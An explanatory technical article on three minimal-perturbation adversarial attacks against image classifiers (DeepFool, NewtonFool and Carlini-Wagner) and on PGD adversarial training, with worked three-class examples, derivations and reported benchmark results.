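# DeepFool, NewtonFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack against adversarially trained image classifiers

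## The problem the attacks solve and the defence they face

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. DeepFool (2015), the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) and NewtonFool (2017) are algorithms for finding them. All three are white-box attacks, meaning that they use the model's outputs and gradients (the rates at which those outputs change as each pixel value changes). The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the classifier during training and trains it on them.

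An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it while its true class stays the same. The condition about the true class matters because an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half of the brightness scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which fools every classifier without revealing a weakness in any of them (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*). Researchers rarely check each altered picture by eye. Instead, they cap the size of the change and assume that a small enough change leaves the true class alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly.

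Papers also differ on which label the attack has to change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares the new label with the one the classifier gave the original picture. Most later work compares it with the correct label, so a picture the classifier already gets wrong needs no change. With a classifier that is 80% accurate, a fifth of the pictures then have a distance of zero.

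### Logits, margins and distances

A classifier with several classes computes one score per class, the logit, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns logits $z_k$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives classes 0, 1 and 2 logits of 3, 0 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 1 and 2.7, so the softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114, and the classifier chooses class 0. Its margin is the logit of the chosen class minus the highest logit of any other class, here 3 − 1 = 2. If an attacker alters the image, the label changes when the margin, still measured from class 0, falls below zero. Adding the same number to all three logits changes neither the probabilities nor the margin, since both depend only on differences between logits.

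The L2 and L-infinity distances both measure the size of a change to an image. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and an attacker raises one value by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, 0.4.

The L-infinity and L2 distances nearly agree when only two values change, but they can differ widely when a whole picture changes. A colour picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.031 but an L2 distance of about 1.74. Shifting a single value by 0.5 makes both distances 0.5. The first change is therefore much smaller than the second in L-infinity but much larger in L2. Carlini and Wagner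 (2016), who built attacks for both measures, concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance perfectly matches human judgement of similarity.

### The shortest change and the fixed limit

Write $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its true class and $\delta$ for the change. A minimal-perturbation attack looks for the shortest change that alters the label:

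$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $p$ is 2 or infinity, depending on the distance used, and $d$ is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both solve this problem approximately. NewtonFool is also designed to make small changes, and it works by lowering the probability of the current class.

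A fixed-limit attack starts from a pixel limit $\epsilon$ and accepts any misclassification inside it:

$$\text{find } \delta \ \text{ with } \ \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d, \quad \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) \neq y$$

In practice the attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class, and maximises it within the limit. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. If class 0 is correct, the loss for the logits above is $-\log 0.844$, or about 0.17.

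*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes the two families as opposite ways of settling one trade-off, in which a more confident error tends to require a larger change to the image. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool favour a small change, so their results tend to sit close to the boundary between two classes. A fixed-limit attack favours a confident error, and its objective doesn't reward changes smaller than the limit.

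The answers are related, though. If the shortest distance that changes a picture's label is $d^*$, then an adversarial example exists within a limit $\epsilon$ exactly when $\epsilon$ is at least $d^*$. Knowing $d^*$ exactly would therefore answer the fixed-limit question for every limit, provided both attacks measure distance the same way. A shortest L2 distance does not directly answer the question for an L-infinity limit.

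Both problems also come in a targeted version, in which the attacker names the wrong class in advance. The condition "any label but $y$" becomes "label $t$". Szegedy and colleagues posed their original problem like this, with the L2 distance and the same restriction to valid pixel values. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so its shortest distance equals the smallest of the targeted ones:

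$$d^*_{\text{untargeted}} = \min_{t \neq y} d^*_t$$

Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. They report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random one, and the distances can differ considerably for the same image. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that standard DeepFool takes no target. Comparing a DeepFool distance with a Carlini-Wagner distance for a random target would therefore compare an easier task with a harder one.

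### Why a found example gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial example at L2 distance 0.8, the shortest distance is at most 0.8, but there may be another example at 0.5 in a direction the attack never tried. An attack that finds no example proves even less, since the search itself may be at fault. The logits of a deep network are not a convex function of the pixels, so a search that follows gradients can reach a point where every small step makes things worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Exhaustive search is impractical. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing exact robust accuracy (the share of all test images still classified correctly under attack within a pixel limit) is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody expects an efficient general method.

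In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how loose the bound is. They used a network small enough for formal proof, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images, targeting all nine wrong digits for each. Then they ran Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. Repeating this while halving the interval of candidate distances locates the true minimum.

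Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases for the L-infinity distance. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average proven minimum was 0.038, an average gap of just under 12%. The gap was 30% or 40% in many instances because gradient descent had settled in an inferior local minimum. Taking a few random steps beforehand did not help much, while a small step toward the true minimum did, but an attacker does not know where that minimum is.

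The result is favourable to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it comes from a tiny network. It does not measure the gap on a large network, where Reluplex could not run. A poor attack always makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Some defences cause this error by spoiling the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the adversarial examples.

The usual remedy is to run many attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach with a pool of minimal-perturbation attacks, and defines the best result relative to that pool. Using many attacks gives a tighter bound on the true minimum distance, but it remains an upper bound.

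### Adversarial training with PGD

Early adversarial training was simple data augmentation. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and mixed them into the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the computation required by introducing a method that needs only one gradient per image. A common version averaged the loss on clean and adversarial images.

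Mądry and colleagues put the whole procedure into one expression. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of allowed changes, the developer seeks

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the fixed-limit attack, which finds the allowed change that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it reduces the loss at that worst change, averaged over the data. If this loss were small enough for a given picture, no attack within $S$, including those not yet invented, could alter the picture's label.

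Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity limit each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves each value by the same amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has strayed too far to the edge of the allowed interval. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; it is descent on the negative of the loss.)

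For each training step on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2, all on the 0–255 pixel scale. The developer draws a batch of labelled pictures and adds a random change within the limit to each. For example, a value that was 100 in the original must stay between 92 and 108, and the random change might move it to 103. If its gradient is positive for the first three PGD steps, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. All the other values in the picture have changed too, so the gradient may turn negative at the fourth step and lower this value to 106. If the gradient is positive for the last three steps, the value ends at 108.

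The weights stay fixed through all seven steps. The developer then holds the altered picture $x'$ fixed, keeps the original correct label $y$, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L(\theta, x', y)$, averaged over the batch. The developer uses the new weights to generate adversarial examples for the next batch. Each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

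It isn't obvious that this lowers the inner maximum, since changing the weights also moves the worst $\delta$. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, one can take the gradient with respect to the weights at an exact maximiser while holding the maximiser fixed. Neither condition holds here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. The support is instead empirical, as Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

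Their case for PGD over an attack that needs less computation is also empirical. Networks trained on one-step adversarial examples with a large limit learned to resist only those examples and had no robustness to PGD. When PGD was run from 100,000 random starts around the same picture, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much worse points within the limit than PGD does. DeepFool, NewtonFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all rely on gradients, so the conjecture is relevant to them, but only within $S$. A minimal-perturbation attack has no such limit and can continue until the label changes.

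The choice of $S$ is therefore part of the defence. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255 or an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Mądry and colleagues' limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale equals 8/255 on the 0–1 scale; on MNIST they trained with a limit of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, taking 40 steps of 0.01. Training a network for L-infinity 8/255 does not ensure that it resists a change of 0.5 to a single pixel value, even though that change is just within the L2 limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues conclude that an attack that exceeds the limits claimed for a defence may be informative but has not broken the defence.

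### A classifier with three classes

The three attacks are easier to compare on a linear classifier small enough to work through by hand. Each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradients vary from point to point. DeepFool, for example, handles this by using the gradients at the current image to approximate the network nearby as linear. For the logits of a linear classifier, this approximation is exact.

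Use the logits from before, 3 for class 0, 0 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. Class 0 leads class 1 by 3 and class 2 by 2. What an attacker needs to know next is how fast each lead shrinks as the input moves, and the difference between two classes' gradients supplies this. Let the gradient of class 1 minus that of class 0 have length 5, let the gradient of class 2 minus that of class 0 have length 2, and let these two difference vectors be perpendicular. Choose axes along them and call the movement along each $a$ and $b$. The leads after the move are

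$$z_0 - z_1 = 3 - 5a, \qquad z_0 - z_2 = 2 - 2b$$

and the L2 length of the move is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Leave aside the restriction to valid pixel values. The classifier keeps the label 0 for as long as both leads stay positive.

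## How DeepFool finds the nearest class boundary

Take a linear classifier with only two classes. One score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, decides the label: one class where $f$ is positive, the other where it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where $f$ is zero, and it is flat, a line if the image has two pixel values and a hyperplane if it has more. A change $\delta$ takes the image $x_0$ to the boundary if $w \cdot \delta = -f(x_0)$. The size of $w \cdot \delta$ is never more than $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and equals it only when $\delta$ is parallel to $w$. No change shorter than $|f(x_0)|/\|w\|_2$ can therefore reach the boundary, and exactly one change of that length does:

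$$\delta^* = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

This is the perpendicular projection of the image onto the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool by extending the formula to several classes and then to nonlinear networks.

### Several classes

Let $c$ be the class that a linear classifier gives the original image. Every other class $k$ has its own boundary with $c$, where the two logits are equal. The lead $z_c - z_k$ takes the place of $f$, and the difference between the two gradients takes the place of $w$, so the distance to that boundary is

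$$d_k = \frac{z_c(x_0) - z_k(x_0)}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_c\|_2}$$

For a linear classifier, the region labelled $c$ contains the points where $c$ scores higher than every other class. Its sides are flat, so the shortest way out is perpendicular to the closest side. DeepFool computes the distance $d_k$ to the boundary with each other class $k$, picks the class with the smallest distance and projects the image onto that boundary. The result is exact for a linear classifier if the projected image has valid pixel values.

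In the three-class example, class 0's logit exceeds class 1's by 3 and the gradient difference has length 5, so the boundary with class 1 is 3/5 = 0.6 away. For class 2, the logit gap and the length are both 2, so the boundary is 2/2 = 1.0 away. Class 1's boundary is nearer, although class 2 has the higher logit, because a move straight towards class 1 closes its gap 2.5 times as fast as a move straight towards class 2 closes that one. DeepFool moves by $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, which makes the logits of classes 0 and 1 equal.

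A tie is not yet a misclassification, so DeepFool multiplies the final change by 1.02. The step becomes 0.612, and class 1 now leads class 0 by 5 × 0.612 − 3 = 0.06. The softmax probabilities of classes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.455, 0.483 and 0.062.

### Networks that are not linear

For a deep network, DeepFool repeats the calculation with fresh gradients at each new image. Starting from the original image, the loop runs as follows:

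1. Compute all the logits at the current image $x_i$, and the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels.
2. For each class $k$ other than $c$, divide the lead of $c$ over $k$ by the length of the gradient difference $w_k = \nabla z_k(x_i) - \nabla z_c(x_i)$.
3. Take the class $l$ with the smallest quotient and add the step $r_i = \dfrac{z_c(x_i) - z_l(x_i)}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\,w_l$ to the image.
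4. If the network still gives the label $c$, return to step 1 with the new image.

When the label changes, DeepFool adds up the steps and multiplies the sum by 1.02. The class $c$ stays fixed, but the nearest rival $l$ can differ from one pass to the next. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that because $c$ is the label the network gave, an attack on a picture the network already mislabels might correct the error.

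With two classes, the loop is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose that moving a distance $a$ along some line leaves the original class with a lead of $3 - 5a + 2a^2$. The boundary is at $a = 1$, where the lead is zero. At the start the slope is −5, so the straight-line approximation puts the boundary at 0.6. The lead there is still 0.72 and the slope has flattened to −2.6, so the next step goes to 0.877, and the ones after that to 0.980 and 0.999. The sequence approaches 1 without passing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the overshoot for this case. Multiplying 0.999 by 1.02 gives 1.019, which is past the boundary.

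Each pass needs one gradient for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet task. The implementation that Papernot and colleagues document lets the user set how many classes to test. It also limits the number of passes and stops when the updates become very small. Testing only the classes with the highest logits can miss the nearest boundary. In the three-class example, testing the runner-up alone would give a distance of 1.0 instead of 0.6.

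### The L-infinity form

For the L-infinity distance, the question is how far the lead can fall if every pixel value may move by at most $t$. Each pixel should move by the full $t$ in whichever direction lowers the lead, and the lead then falls by $t$ times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient difference. That sum is the L1 norm, $\|w_k\|_1$. DeepFool therefore divides by the L1 norm when it looks for the nearest class, and the step becomes

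$$r_i = \frac{z_c(x_i) - z_l(x_i)}{\|w_l\|_1}\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_l)$$

Suppose the image in the three-class example has two pixel values, and the gradient difference for class 1 is (3, 4), which has length 5. The L2 step is then (0.36, 0.48), with a length of 0.6 and a largest change of 0.48. The L-infinity step changes both pixels by 3/7, or about 0.43, so its largest change is smaller, but its length is slightly greater, at 0.606. The perpendicular gradient difference for class 2 could be (1.6, −1.2), which has an L1 norm of 2.8. Class 2 would then be 2/2.8, or about 0.71, away in L-infinity distance, so class 1 would still be the nearest.

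### Is the change minimal?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the procedure greedy and say it may not converge to the shortest change, but they believe the very small changes it found are good approximations. A change can be longer than necessary for several reasons besides the deliberate 2% overshoot.

The loop stops at the first label change, even if the last step went well past the boundary, and no later step brings the image back. If the curvature in the one-dimensional example is reversed, so that the lead is $3 - 5a - 2a^2$, the boundary is at 0.5. The starting lead and slope are the same as before, so DeepFool again steps to 0.6. The label has changed there, so it returns 0.612, which is 22% more than necessary.

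A curved boundary also affects the direction of the perturbation. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, because otherwise sliding the path's end point along the boundary would shorten it. Each DeepFool step is perpendicular to an approximate boundary computed where the step begins. The sum of several such steps may not be perpendicular to the real boundary where the image ends up, and the loop never checks the total distance from the original image.

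Pixel clipping causes a different error. The published algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so an implementation that must return a valid image has to clip them. *SmoothFool*, by Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, explains that ordinary clipping truncates each pixel independently, which alters the change that the attack computed. In the two-pixel image, suppose the first value is 0.2 and the second is 0.8. The step towards class 1 was (0.36, 0.48), but the second pixel can rise by only 0.2. The clipped step lowers the lead from 3 to 1.12 and does not change the label. If the implementation clips after every pass, further passes bring the first pixel's total increase to 0.73, and the length of the change grows from 0.6 to 0.76. If class 2 had been 0.7 away instead of 1.0, in a direction with no pixel at its limit, it would have been the better choice. DeepFool would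 still have chosen class 1, because its quotients do not take the pixel limits into account.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured the first two effects in *SuperDeepFool*. They took the changes that DeepFool found for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and gradually shrank each one without changing its direction. If the changes had been minimal, nearly all of them would have stopped fooling the classifier as soon as they were shortened. The share that still fooled it dropped sharply only at about 0.9 of the original length, so many of the changes were roughly 10% longer than necessary, even in the same direction.

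The direction of DeepFool's changes was a bigger problem. A minimal change is perpendicular to the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular is 1. DeepFool reached 0.89 on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WideResNet-28-10, which are much deeper. The last two cosines correspond to angles of about 82 and 78 degrees, so the changes ran almost parallel to the boundary.

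Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, the loop converges to a point on the boundary if the gradient does not become too short or change too quickly and the boundary is close enough to the starting image. The theorem does not cover the angle at which the change meets the boundary, so the poor cosines do not contradict it.

Their remedy is to run DeepFool until the label changes, take the gradient difference at the final point, and project the total change onto that direction. If the label reverts to the original, the procedure repeats from the new point. On a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, the median L2 change for CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.26 with DeepFool to 0.09, while the average number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 25. On a normally trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09. Another CIFAR-10 comparison, using an architecture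 from earlier studies, found a smaller gap, with medians of 0.15 and 0.10. The researchers were promoting their own attack, but a shorter change that works still proves that the longer one was not minimal.

Cinà and colleagues tested DeepFool on five CIFAR-10 models, four of which had a defence. They plotted robust accuracy against the allowed distance for each attack, then plotted it again using the shortest change that any attack had found for each image. Their optimality score compares how far the two curves fall below a flat line at the model's ordinary accuracy, so an attack that always matched the best known change would score 100%. For L2, DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox software library's version and 32.3% in the ART library's version, while the best attack scored 92.9%. For L-infinity, the Foolbox version scored 46.8%.

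Failed attacks lower the optimality score, as does excess length, so the score does not translate directly into excess length. The ART version, for instance, failed to change the label on about 15% of the images. Foolbox's L2 version almost always succeeded and took about a thirteenth as long as the best attack. DeepFool therefore gives a quick but often loose upper bound on the shortest distance.

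### The original experiments

There were few other attacks in 2015 when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, none of them adversarially trained. They compared it with two earlier methods. One was the optimisation procedure of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of minimisation problems for each image. The other was the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which uses one gradient to shift every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.

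Their measure of robustness is the length of the change divided by the length of the image, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

Here $\hat r(x)$ is the change the attack found for image $x$. A value of 0.02 means that the change is, on average, 2% as long as the image's vector of pixel values. The same change adds less to the average for a bright image than for a dark one, and the value is not a limit on how much any one pixel changes. The table gives the averages as percentages, with the computing time per image in brackets.

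| Network and test set | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (110 ms) | 100% (20 ms) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% (50 ms) | 39% (10 ms) | 12% (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1,100 ms) | 12% (180 ms) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% (220 ms) | 13% (50 ms) | 3.9% (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% (510 ms) | 3.5% (50 ms) | not run |
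| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (800 ms) | 4.7% (80 ms) | not run |

The two ImageNet networks ran on a graphics processor and the others on a 2015 laptop without one, so the times are comparable only within a row. DeepFool found slightly smaller changes to the images than the procedure of Szegedy and colleagues did, and it was at least 30 times faster, usually finishing in fewer than three passes through the loop.

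The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. That method can't choose a perturbation size for each image, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave every image the smallest size that fooled the network on 90% of them, even though some images needed much less. The method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the L-infinity distance better than L2. When they measured both attacks in L-infinity, DeepFool's average advantage on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks fell from 3.5–5 times to 2–3 times.

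Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that a change 1,000 times smaller than the image was enough to fool ImageNet classifiers. By their own averages, the change was about 370 times smaller for CaffeNet and 530 times smaller for GoogLeNet. These changes were still tiny, and later work has found smaller ones for other ImageNet networks.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to generate training data. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five extra epochs (passes through the training set) on adversarial images alone, at half the previous learning rate. They generated the images once and reused them in all five epochs, whereas adversarial training with PGD generates new ones for every batch. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the networks on fast gradient sign images and on clean images.

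Fine-tuning on DeepFool images raised $\hat\rho_{\text{adv}}$ by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on the Network in Network model. It also slightly lowered the test error on ordinary images, for example from 22.6% to 20.0% on the CIFAR-10 LeNet. Fine-tuning on fast gradient sign images instead raised the Network in Network model's test error from 11.5% to 21.2%, and in some cases lowered its robustness.

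Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that overly large fast gradient sign changes were the cause. To test this, they multiplied the DeepFool changes by 2 and by 3 before fine-tuning, and the gain in robustness shrank. They illustrate the problem with a handwritten 1 that turns into something like a 7 as the change grows. If the true class changes but the training label doesn't, the network learns from a wrong label.

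The choice of attack also affected the measurement. The DeepFool paper reports a test in which the Network in Network model was fine-tuned on fast gradient sign images at a lower learning rate. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch, which DeepFool detected. But the same concern applies to the paper's main result, since DeepFool both supplied the training images and measured the gain. Fine-tuning may have moved the boundaries farther away, or it may have made them harder for DeepFool to find. Without a stronger attack on the fine-tuned networks, it is impossible to tell how much of the 50% gain was a real increase in the shortest distance.

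### Why the original label stays near the top

DeepFool's search for the nearest boundary also determines what kind of mistake it causes. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, attacked four networks (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) using 10,000 ImageNet images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. After DeepFool altered an image, its original label never ranked below third among the 1,000 classes, and in almost all cases the top two classes swapped places.

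At the boundary that DeepFool aims for, the original class and the new class have equal logits. If the classifier is linear, every other boundary is at least as far away, so no other class has a higher logit. The 2% overshoot then puts the original class in second place, unless another boundary lies within that extra distance. A real network is not linear, and the last step may go too far and cross another boundary, which could explain why the original class occasionally ends in third place. In the three-class example, class 0 ends in second place with a probability of 0.455, just behind class 1 at 0.483.

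However, the geometry does not guarantee that the top two classes swap. In the same example, the new label, class 1, started in third place, but its boundary was nearest because its gradient difference was longer. Mopuri and colleagues explain their result by saying that the nearest class is the one ranked second or third before the attack. This observation about these four networks suggests that the lengths of their gradient differences varied too little to outweigh the gaps between the logits.

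The new label is often plausible. GoogLeNet relabelled a mixing bowl as eggnog, which the training pictures typically show in a bowl or similar container. To compare attacks, Mopuri and colleagues calculated the share of images whose original label falls outside the top $K$ predictions, for values of $K$ from 1 to 100, and took the area under the curve. DeepFool scored 0.02 on all four networks, and PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83.

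PGD and DeepFool had different tasks, although Mopuri and colleagues take PGD's high scores as a sign of its superiority. PGD could change every pixel value by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale, and it kept raising the loss after the label had changed. DeepFool stopped at the first wrong label, so its low score reflects that stopping rule and does not measure how far it could have demoted the original label with the same allowance.

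## How NewtonFool lowers the probability of the current class

DeepFool compares the original class with every other class before each step. *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Jang, Wu and Jha, 2017) introduced NewtonFool, which tracks only the original class. At each step, NewtonFool computes how the softmax probability of that class changes with each pixel value, then moves the image in the direction that lowers the probability fastest. This requires one gradient per step, however many classes there are.

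Jang and colleagues assume that, close to the original picture, there is another point where the network is almost certain that the picture does not belong to its original class. They call this assumption aggressive. Adversarial training with PGD works directly against it, because it trains the network to keep the correct class probable even at the worst point that PGD finds within the pixel limit.

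### From a target probability to a step

Let $p$ be the probability of the original class $c$ at the current image, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the pixel values. A small change $d$ brings the probability to about $p + g \cdot d$. If the attacker wants it to be $p_{\text{next}}$ after the step, $d$ has to satisfy

$$p + g \cdot d = p_{\text{next}}$$

This is one equation with as many unknowns as there are pixel values, so it has infinitely many solutions. The shortest one is parallel to $g$, for the same reason that the shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it:

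$$d = -\frac{p - p_{\text{next}}}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g$$

Its length is $(p - p_{\text{next}})/\|g\|_2$. It remains to choose $p_{\text{next}}$, and Jang and colleagues derive it from two limits. With $C$ classes, the probabilities sum to one, so if class $c$ is below $1/C$, some other class must be above $1/C$ and the label has changed. There is no need to aim lower than that. They also want small changes, so they cap each step at a fraction $\eta$ of the original image's L2 length. NewtonFool takes the longest step that respects both limits:

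$$\|d\|_2 = \min\left(\eta\,\|x_0\|_2,\ \frac{p - 1/C}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

It then computes $p$ and $g$ again at the new image and repeats. In the experiments $\eta$ was 0.01, so no step was longer than 1% of the original image's length. The total change has no such limit. The Foolbox version runs for 100 steps by default, and 100 steps of 1% in the same direction would add up to a change as long as the original image.

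### A mixture of all the boundaries

Differentiating the softmax formula shows where the steps lead. The direction in which $p$ falls fastest is

$$-g = p \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_c)$$

Each bracket is a gradient difference of the kind DeepFool uses, and points straight at the boundary with class $k$ if the classifier is linear. DeepFool picks one of these directions, while NewtonFool adds them all, weighting each by the current probability of its class. With two classes there is a single term, so on a linear classifier the two attacks move along the same line. With more classes, NewtonFool's first step may not point straight at any boundary.

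In the three-class example, class 0 starts with a probability of 0.844. Class 1 has a probability of 0.042 and a gradient difference of length 5, which gives a pull of 0.21 along $a$. Class 2 has a probability of 0.114 and a gradient difference of length 2, which gives a pull of 0.23 along $b$. The first direction is therefore almost halfway between $a$ and $b$, about 47 degrees from the shortest route. An attacker who followed it in a straight line would cross into class 1 after a distance of 0.886, although the boundary is only 0.6 away.

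Repeated small steps do better because the direction changes between steps. Suppose the original image has length 10, so the cap on each step's length is 0.1. As the image moves, class 1 gains probability faster than class 2 and gets more weight in the mixture. By the seventh step, the direction is only 9 degrees from the shortest route. That step takes the image just past the boundary, at $a = 0.602$ and $b = 0.320$, a total change of 0.681.

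This is still 14% longer than necessary, and smaller steps would remove only part of the excess. With infinitely small steps, the path would reach the boundary at a distance of 0.657. Under the straight-line approximation, each step is the shortest that gives the desired fall in probability. The sum of the steps is not the shortest change that alters the label, because the early steps move partly toward class 2 and no later step reverses that movement.

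Starting from the original image, NewtonFool takes its first step in the same direction as an L2 version of PGD that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. This is because the loss for class $c$ is $-\log p$, and its gradient, $-g/p$, points along NewtonFool's step. Unlike PGD, NewtonFool does not keep the image within an allowed region. The L-infinity form of PGD also moves in a different direction because it uses only the gradient's signs.

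NewtonFool can fail when the logits are far apart because it works with probabilities, a problem DeepFool avoids. If all the logits in the example are multiplied by 100, the boundaries do not move, and DeepFool still finds the one with class 1 at 0.6 because the leads and gradients grow in proportion. But the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 become so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient $g$ is then also zero, so NewtonFool has no direction to follow. A very small but nonzero gradient does less harm because the cap then sets the length of the step.

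### Newton's method or gradient descent?

NewtonFool is based on Newton's method, as is DeepFool's loop for two classes. Jang and colleagues start from the equation $p(x) = 0$, and the formula for $d$ is the Newton step for one equation in many unknowns. The step points along the negative gradient of $p$, so they concede that the algorithm is "nothing but gradient descent" with a particular step size. They claim, however, that the structure of the softmax output determines the step size once $\eta$ is fixed, whereas gradient descent normally needs a step size tuned by trial and error.

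Newton's method is attractive because it is fast near a solution. Under suitable conditions it converges quadratically, so each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. One condition is that the gradient isn't zero at the solution. A point with $p = 0$ would violate this, because $p$ can't go below zero and its gradient there would have to be zero. (With finite logits, a softmax probability never reaches zero.) Jang and colleagues therefore argue that the attack in effect solves $p(x) = p^*$ for some positive $p^*$ at which the label has already changed. The gradient need not be zero at such a point, so the convergence result can apply. They present this argument as heuristic and don't say how best to choose $p^*$, beyond noting that $1/C$ is low enough.

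The three-class example shows that little of this may matter in practice. Without the cap, the first step would have a length of 1.95, more than three times the distance to the nearest boundary. This is because the softmax probability is nearly flat where the network is confident, so the slope at the start greatly understates how soon the probability will drop. The cap of 0.1 prevents such a long step, but it also sets the length of the first eight steps. The Newton formula first sets the length at the ninth step, which brings $p$ from 0.343 to within 0.0001 of one third, as intended, but by then the label has been different for two steps.

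### When to stop

The label always changes once the current class's probability falls below $1/C$, but it can change much earlier. It is only guaranteed to stay the same while that probability is above one half. Between these two values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. In the example, class 0 is no longer the predicted class at 0.442, because class 1 has 0.445 by then. With 43 classes, $1/C$ is about 0.023, but the label can change just below 0.5 if one other class has nearly all the remaining probability.

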